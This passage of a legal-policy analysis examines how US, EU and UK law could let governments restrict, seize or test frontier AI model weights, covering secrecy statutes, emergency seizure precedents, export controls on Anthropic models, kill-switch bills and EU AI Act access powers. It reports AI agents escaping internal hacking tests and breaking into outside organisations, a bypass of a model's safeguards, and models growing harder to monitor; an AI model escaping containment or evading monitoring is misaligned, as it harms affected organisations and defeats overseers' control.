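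If the weights are Restricted Data, the attorney general could probably get an injunction against publishing them. To obtain them, the government would need a different provision of the Act, which already lets the Energy Department and the NRC subpoena testimony and documents to help enforce it. Zhang and Henderson think officials could use this power to evaluate the outputs of a model they suspect of revealing nuclear secrets. The department should be able to get the results of the developer's own nuclear-related tests of the model, but a demand for the weights would face the same dispute over whether they are "documents" that weakens other subpoenas.

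The Act also requires anyone who makes a discovery useful in producing special nuclear material or atomic energy to describe it to the government within 180 days, unless they file a patent application in that time. A developer whose model found a better way to enrich uranium would have to report the method but would not have to hand over the model.

Officials could still put pressure on a developer by announcing that a set of its weights contained Restricted Data. The developer would have to worry about every employee who could open the file, and it might offer the government access in return for guidance on handling the weights lawfully.

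### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies examine patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order can apply to an invention in which the government has no financial interest. It lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison.

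Under the Act, an applicant whose invention would otherwise have earned a patent can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest.

The Act reaches weights only if the developer puts them in a patent application, which it has no reason to do. An application describes how an invention works, so officials might learn a new training technique from it, but they would not receive the trained model. A developer can avoid the Act altogether by keeping the technique a trade secret. The compensation rule is still worth copying in any law that lets the government stop a company from selling its own model.

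### Clearances

A developer needs cleared people and premises to host a classified test. To get them cleared, a government agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor the company for work that requires classified information, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then investigates it. Clearances often take months, so an agency with a 30-day limit should sponsor the developer long before there is a model to test.

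The developer signs a security agreement that lets officials review its protection of classified information at reasonable intervals. The company must appoint a security officer, have its senior managers cleared, run a programme to detect insider threats, and report suspicious contacts and changes in ownership. If foreign investors have influence over the company, the government may require changes to its board. After a break-in to a classified system, the company must let Defense Department investigators examine the affected equipment. The agreement does not require the company to let officials test a commercial model on its other systems. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but the duties continue as long as the company holds classified material.

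Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, up to the Secret level, for a particular contract. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, so an employee who is refused one has little chance of winning in court.

Frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad. If the government classified the model, these researchers would have to stop working on weights they had helped to train. If it classified only the test, a small cleared team could run it and everyone else could keep working.

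The closest real example, the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, concerned customers' access to the models. The Commerce Department acted after Amazon's chief executive passed on a warning about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

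| Source of the restriction | What it can cover | Does it give the government the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Versions made for the government, and its tests and results | No, though a contract might |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons information, and perhaps weights that contain it | Not directly; a subpoena in a nuclear inquiry might |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Techniques described in a patent application | No |
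| Facility clearance | Premises and systems used for classified work | No |

### A classification statute for AI

Congress could let the government classify private AI work, much as it did with nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) concludes that no existing law gives an agency this power and that the Atomic Energy Act is a ready precedent for granting it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team that published the analysis calls it a starting point for future work.

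The case for such a law is that nobody can withdraw information once it is public. Someone who obtains a model's weights needs only computers to use them, whereas a country that obtains a bomb design still needs nuclear material and factories. But secrecy is also harder to enforce for AI, because the research needs no rare materials and leaks spread easily online, as classified military documents did through Discord chat rooms in 2023.

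The free-speech objection is that classification would stop people from publishing their own work, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have required proof that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark thinks that a restraint on AI research would meet that standard only with hard evidence, and wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated any such destruction. The hacking incidents of 2026 give the government more evidence to cite, but they were far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

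The free-speech objection is much stronger for research than for weights. Engineers read and discuss training code, so Mark expects courts to treat it as speech. He relies partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999), in which a federal appeals court protected a mathematician's encryption code, though the court later withdrew that opinion. Weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people don't exchange ideas by reading them. A 2024 Lawfare article argues that there is no general speech right to distribute weights. A law limited to the weights of demonstrably dangerous models would therefore have the best chance in court, but it would leave the training methods unprotected.

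Mark also lists the safeguards that courts expect when officials must approve speech in advance: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. A clause with those features might read:

> "If testing shows that a model would give substantial help in attacking critical infrastructure, the agency may order the developer to keep its weights secret for up to 90 days. The order lapses after seven days unless the agency proves its case to a federal judge. The United States will compensate the developer for losses that the order causes. The order gives the agency no right to a copy."

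The agency in the example case could not issue this order, because it would first have to test the model. A secrecy statute would need its own access clause, because without one it would work only against developers that had already given the government access to their models.

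## Seizing or controlling a model in an emergency

In an emergency, the government has some power to stop a developer from releasing a model and a little power to make the developer work for it, but almost none to take the weights from an American developer. In 2026 the government forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models and threatened to compel its services, but neither step gave the government any weights.

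### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before the steelworkers' union was due to begin a national strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies obeyed but sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

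Justice Black wrote for the majority that such an order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take industrial property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Congress had also rejected a 1947 proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. The government relied instead on the president's role as commander in chief, but Black held that this role does not include taking private property to keep factories running.

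Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, under which the president's power depends on what Congress has done. The table applies his three categories to an order to take a developer's weights.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | When an order to take weights would belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest, because it combines the president's power with Congress's | A statute lets officials take weights |
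| Neither authorised nor opposed it | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | A judge decides that Congress has not dealt with the subject |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | Weakest; the president needs a constitutional power that Congress can't limit | A judge decides that the existing seizure laws are meant to be the only ones |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category of presidential power because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem. A developer would argue that the same reasoning applies to its weights. The DPA originally let the president requisition equipment and materials for national defence if the need was immediate and every other means of getting them on fair terms had failed. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The remaining seizure powers have strict conditions, which would mean little if a president could ignore them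 for any new kind of property.

The government would reply that Congress wrote those laws for factories and raw materials and has never rejected a power to take weights. Bills such as S. 2938 have not reached a vote. I think the developer has the better argument, but a judge might hesitate to rule that way while a model was attacking a power grid.

The government's best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Iran, the United States agreed to end lawsuits by American companies against the Iranian government and send the claims to an international tribunal. Although no statute authorised the president to suspend those lawsuits, the Supreme Court upheld the suspension, partly because presidents had long settled claims of this kind and Congress had accepted the practice. But presidents have no similar history of taking software from American companies, and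 the Court stressed that its decision was narrow.

Congress could move a seizure into the strongest category by authorising it in a statute. S. 2938 would authorise a demand for weights, but its remedies are fines and a ban on deployment, so it would not clearly let officials enter a building and take a copy. Congress could authorise that by reviving the 1950 requisition power and adding model weights to the property it covers. The Fourth Amendment and the duty to pay compensation would still apply.

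### The wartime power that survives

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is one of the two seizure laws whose conditions Truman had not met. The act is better known for the military draft. The power to draft people ended in 1973, but section 18 has no expiry date and remains in the US Code. It works in three steps:

1. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. Purchases for the old Atomic Energy Commission also qualify.
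2. A government agency orders them from a company that can produce them.
3. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president may take immediate possession of its plant or other facility and run it to produce what the government ordered.

The government must pay fair compensation. An executive who wilfully refuses an order can go to prison for up to three years and pay a fine of up to $50,000.

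The agency in the example case can't use this power, because it wants to test a model that the developer made for sale to everyone. The Pentagon would have a better case if Congress had funded a hacking model exclusively for military use and the developer refused to build it. Even then, the developer could argue that software is not an "article" or "material". The law lets the president take only the facilities of the company that refused the order, but many developers train their models in a cloud company's data centres.

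Officials who got past those problems might still be unable to use the servers they seized. The steel mills Truman seized could keep running because their managers and workers stayed. A seized data centre might hold only encrypted weights, and the engineers with the keys and the know-how could resign. Another law lets the president take over factories that can make arms or military supplies, but only during a war or when one is imminent.

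### Emergency economic powers after the tariff decision

In *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff decision, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority reached that result through ordinary statutory interpretation, without the major questions doctrine, so an official can't expect a generous reading of IEEPA just because a case raises no major question.

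A president who tried to take weights under IEEPA would have a weaker argument than the one for tariffs, because the act limits when he may confiscate property. Under a power Congress added in 2001, he may do so only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked from abroad, and he may take only the property of foreign people, organisations or countries that took part in or helped with the hostilities or attack. If a hostile government stole a developer's weights, stored them on a rented server in Virginia and then attacked the United States, the president might be able to confiscate that copy. He could not use this power to take the original from the American developer.

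IEEPA's power to block transactions is broader. Blocking property freezes it but does not transfer ownership to the government. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a model and its answers arguably count as such materials, which would make IEEPA a weak basis even for stopping a release.

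### Paying for a seized business

In 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, much as Truman later did with steel. One owner sued for the losses its mine had suffered under government control. The government replied that it had taken only token possession, since the company's managers had stayed in charge. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court found a real taking, because officials had made the managers act as government agents, fly the flag and put up signs declaring the mine to be United States property. By five votes to four, the Court upheld an award of about $2,200 for the part of the loss that the government's operation had caused.

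A government that ran a developer's data centre for a month would therefore owe compensation even if it left the staff in place, and the amount could be much larger than the mine owner received. The Army had used an Omaha laundry for several years, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Court required the government to pay for the customers the business had lost in that time. A developer that could not serve its customers for a month would make the same claim.

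Paying compensation doesn't make an unauthorised seizure lawful. Justice Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these were contractual limits, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

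On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would name it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide its services without the restrictions. He did not ask for a copy of any weights.

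Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court has ruled on whether doing so would have been lawful.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, and challenges under each are heard in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also reasoned from the DPA threat that officials could hardly have believed Anthropic would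 sabotage its models if, days earlier, they had proposed declaring the company essential to national security.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims. Relying on *Youngstown*, Anthropic had argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution let the president tell every agency to stop using its products. She held that Anthropic had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. The ruling doesn't help a president who wants to seize weights, because the order concerned the government's own purchases, whereas Truman's order in *Youngstown* took other people's property.

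The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the court would probably agree to do so. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in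 October.

The two courts disagree about how far to trust the Pentagon's account of a risk, which matters for any emergency order that rests on a prediction. But Katsas was applying a statute that gave the defence secretary power to exclude risky suppliers, which is Jackson's strongest category of presidential power. Such deference would be much harder to justify for an official acting without a statute. The California case also shows developers that emails and public statements revealing a wish to punish a company can undo an order that officials later defend on security grounds.

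### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

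The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the export regulations allow the department to use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used such notices for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers. It had never before issued one covering every foreigner in the world.

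Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models would have. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security.

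Both sides agreed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the source a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. He said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts murky. LBC reported that Anthropic also said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

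The main legal criticism is that using a model remotely is not an export. The letter relied partly on the idea of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review argues that a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer receives no technology, because the weights, code and design stay on Anthropic's servers. The department said in a 2016 rule that the possibility of access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

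The department could answer that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that machines run, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the department a better argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require proof that Anthropic's filters could not catch them. He also points out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already applied.

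I find the criticism persuasive as it applies to customers, but weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because both analyses treat giving someone the weights as the clearest example of releasing the technology.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored both models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Legion then dropped its case, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department could issue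 another.

The letter stopped access but transferred no weights to the government. A similar letter to the developer in the example case would not by itself let the agency test the model. The model has no customers yet, so the letter would mainly keep foreign staff and partners away from it. This could disrupt the developer's last weeks of work and push it to offer a test in return for a licence. The developer could instead fight the letter by arguing that the department was using export controls to get something that export law doesn't provide.

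### Emergency orders in Congress

Two bills from July 2026 would replace this improvisation with a defined power to stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted.

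The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who sent a letter like the one of 12 June for that reason would be acting against the will of Congress, the category in which Jackson considered executive power weakest.

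Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the "kill switch" bill on 23 July. The previous week, the AI company Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in by an AI agent. OpenAI confirmed that the agent combined its GPT model with an unreleased one and had escaped from an internal hacking test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model. Roll Call reports fines of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

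Either fine might fail to deter a developer that expects enough revenue from a model. A developer that expected to earn $500 million a month could be fined up to $300 million a month for one continuing violation of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, so it might still gain by disobeying. Under the kill switch bill, it could be fined $600 million a month. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties are therefore an important part of its deterrent.

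The FRONTIER Act leaves the commerce secretary with a problem of evidence. In the example case, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before any government tester had used the model. The secretary could rely on the developer's own results or, for the very largest developers, on a warning from the private verifier, which would have 72 hours to report such a risk. A preliminary finding might be enough to hold up the release for 45 days, but the bill would not let officials use that time to test the model. Congress could fix this with a clause such as:

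> "While an emergency order is in force, the developer shall let the agency test the model for the risk named in the order, on computers that the developer controls. If the developer refuses, or can no longer keep those computers secure, the agency may ask a federal judge for permission to take a copy of the weights. The judge shall rule within 48 hours."

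## Demanding access under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has the kind of access power that Congress is still debating. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, including its weights, without asking a judge first. It cannot send officials to collect the weights, but a developer that refuses risks a fine and could eventually lose access to the European market. Lawyers disagree about whether the power covers a model before its release, when an agency would most want to test it.

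### From questions to fines

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US bills. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes cyber offence among the risks, so if the AI Office tested a model's hacking ability, it could state that purpose openly.

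Most cases will start with Article 91. It lets the Commission ask for the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before sending a request, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

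Under Article 92 the AI Office can test a model directly, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds. Officials may evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers under Article 91 are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. They can therefore investigate systemic risks without first sending a questionnaire. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards. Officials would be wise to hold one, because it is their best chance to learn which versions of the model exist and which tools the developer's staff use on them.

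The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

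Blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web, so officials need not prove that the model is dangerous. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $30 billion in annual sales could owe up to $900 million. At $1 million a day, the minimum in S. 2938, a fine would take nearly two and a half years to reach that total. Unlike a daily fine, the EU maximum does not rise the longer a refusal lasts, but the Commission must consider the length of a breach when it sets the amount.

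### What the Commission can order

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. They appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under this regulation, a decision requesting access may cover:

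- query access through an API;
- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- permission to inspect and modify the system's state while the testers interact with the model.

The access may match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the decision can set minimum speeds.

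The draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* already contained the whole list, but some of the conditions changed. The draft would have let the Commission make a developer "disable and remove" logging that could track the Commission's testers. The final text mentions only disabling it, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. This helps keep test questions secret, if the Commission can trust that the logging is really off. But it is also dangerous, because developers use logs to find out what an escaped agent did, so the experts should keep a complete log themselves.

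"Access to model weights" more naturally means deep access on the developer's servers than a copy of the weights. Testers who fine-tune a model on those servers already have access to its weights in a sense. The regulation has no rules on storing or returning a 4-terabyte file, and its rules on sending material to the Commission are written for signed documents. The Commission could still try to order a transfer of the weights if it explained why testing on the developer's servers would not work, though US export law might prevent it.

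A developer that received such an order could argue that the weights clause is invalid. Under the EU treaties, an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it, and Article 92 never mentions weights. The Commission would answer that "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended, and that the law's example, source code, is also closely guarded. The Commission has the better argument for access on the developer's servers, but its argument for obtaining a copy of the weights is weaker.

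For the example case, the central part of a decision could read:

> "The Commission requests access to Model X under Article 92(3) of the AI Act, to investigate whether the model can break into computer networks. For 15 working days from the date below, the developer shall let the named experts query and fine-tune the version with the fewest safeguards, on servers that the developer controls. The developer shall not log their prompts. The experts will keep a full log and take away only scores and transcripts. Refusal may lead to a fine under Article 101."

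### Limits on the demand

The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is a loose test. The general principle of proportionality in EU law is stricter, because it requires officials to choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. US subpoena law has no such rule. A developer that has offered a hosted test therefore has a stronger argument in an EU court than in a US one that it should not have to hand over a copy of the weights.

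Article 94 of the Act gives developers the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product checks. Under that regulation, a company gets at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a decision against it, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. A developer would argue that this covers a decision requesting access. If the AI Office gave notice on a Monday, the comment period would end on day 15. If it then issued its decision on day 16 and allowed five working days to comply, the testers might not get in until day 23, leaving them one week of the agency's 30 days. To give the testers longer, the AI Office would have to justify skipping the comment period or start much earlier.

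The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months and ten days. Suing does not suspend the decision, so the developer has to request a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. It could argue this well against a demand for a copy of its weights, since nobody can undo a leak, but poorly against a demand for an API account. The developer has to go to court to stop the demand, unlike in the United States, where an agency usually has to go to court to enforce a subpoena. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

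Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Outside lawyers and experts whom it has named in advance can see nearly everything else, but must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years. A developer that is still fighting the request for access may therefore know little about the Commission's concerns beyond the reasons given in the request. The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine.

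Article 78 of the Act requires officials to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. Its duty of confidentiality expressly covers trade secrets and source code, and also binds the outside experts.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The main obstacle to testing an unreleased model is Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, these provisions mean the AI Office could not demand the model in the example case for another month.

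The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. The new regulation lets the Commission take urgent action to keep a model off the market if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act.

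These provisions can be reconciled with the exclusion. Once a developer releases a model, it is accountable for how it trained and tested that model, and officials can ask for the records. But this doesn't mean they can examine the model before its release. The emergency power is also open to challenge because it appears only in the implementing regulation, whereas the EU's laws on large digital platforms grant such a power in the legislation itself.

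The dispute became practical after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. An anonymous Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

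Scannell's reading is better for a model that its developer had never released. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. Article 2(8) brings "testing in real world conditions" back under the Act, but the Act defines this as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use, and an escape fits that definition poorly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying its powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

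The argument is much weaker for a model that customers were already using, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. One of the two OpenAI models was its flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), a report from a small technology site. The Commission could therefore win its first case on the released models without settling what it may do about unreleased ones.

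For the example case, the official's reply matters more than the lawyers' argument. According to the official, the AI Office's powers do not cover an unreleased model that stays inside its test environment. But a model can count as on the market before its public launch. Supplying it to a business partner in the EU, even free of charge, would probably be enough, so a limited preview could end the exclusion.

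Whether the Act covers staff use of a model is less certain. Its preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The Act could therefore cover a model that a company relies on to serve its customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope, and Apollo Research finds a case for applying the Act once a company deploys a system internally. In the example case, the AI Office could ask whether the developer's engineers use the model to build or run products that the company sells in Europe.

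| Situation of the model | Can the AI Office demand access? |
|---|---|
| In training or contained tests | Probably not before release |
| Escaped from a test and caused harm in the EU | Disputed; the Commission's official says yes |
| Used by staff to provide a product sold in the EU | Arguable |
| New version built on the same pre-training run as a released model | Probably, since the Commission treats both as one model |
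| Previewed by a business partner in the EU | Probably |
| On sale in the EU | Yes |

The AI Office could also prepare its request in advance and send it on the day of release. This would work reasonably well for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict it if the tests go badly, but the request would come too late for a model with published weights.

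### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The news agency Agence Europe counted more than 30 recipients. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request as long as it does not mislead the Commission, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no exception for simple requests, so a developer would be rash to ignore one.

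The Commission's requests covered security against threats, independent outside testing, and monitoring after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. It also asked about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

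In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents, after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

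By early December no request for access under Article 92 had become public. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can demand access without first opening proceedings. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the condition for testing a model to check compliance.

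A small staff is one likely reason for the slow start. Stan put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people, barely one for each company that received a request in August. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought expert input on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models. Politics may be another reason, since President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July. In a November open letter, several advocacy groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

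In the best-known case so far, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. At that time, the AI Office could not yet compel access. The new powers should shorten such talks, at least for models the developer wants to sell in Europe.

### Britain and China

Britain would need a new law to demand access to an unreleased general-purpose model. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The government created the institute in 2023 without a statute, so it has no power of its own to demand a model or fine a company that refuses. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, has a similar power in another field. Under the Online Safety Act 2023,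 it can require online services to let it remotely view their algorithms at work, but only to enforce those services' safety duties.

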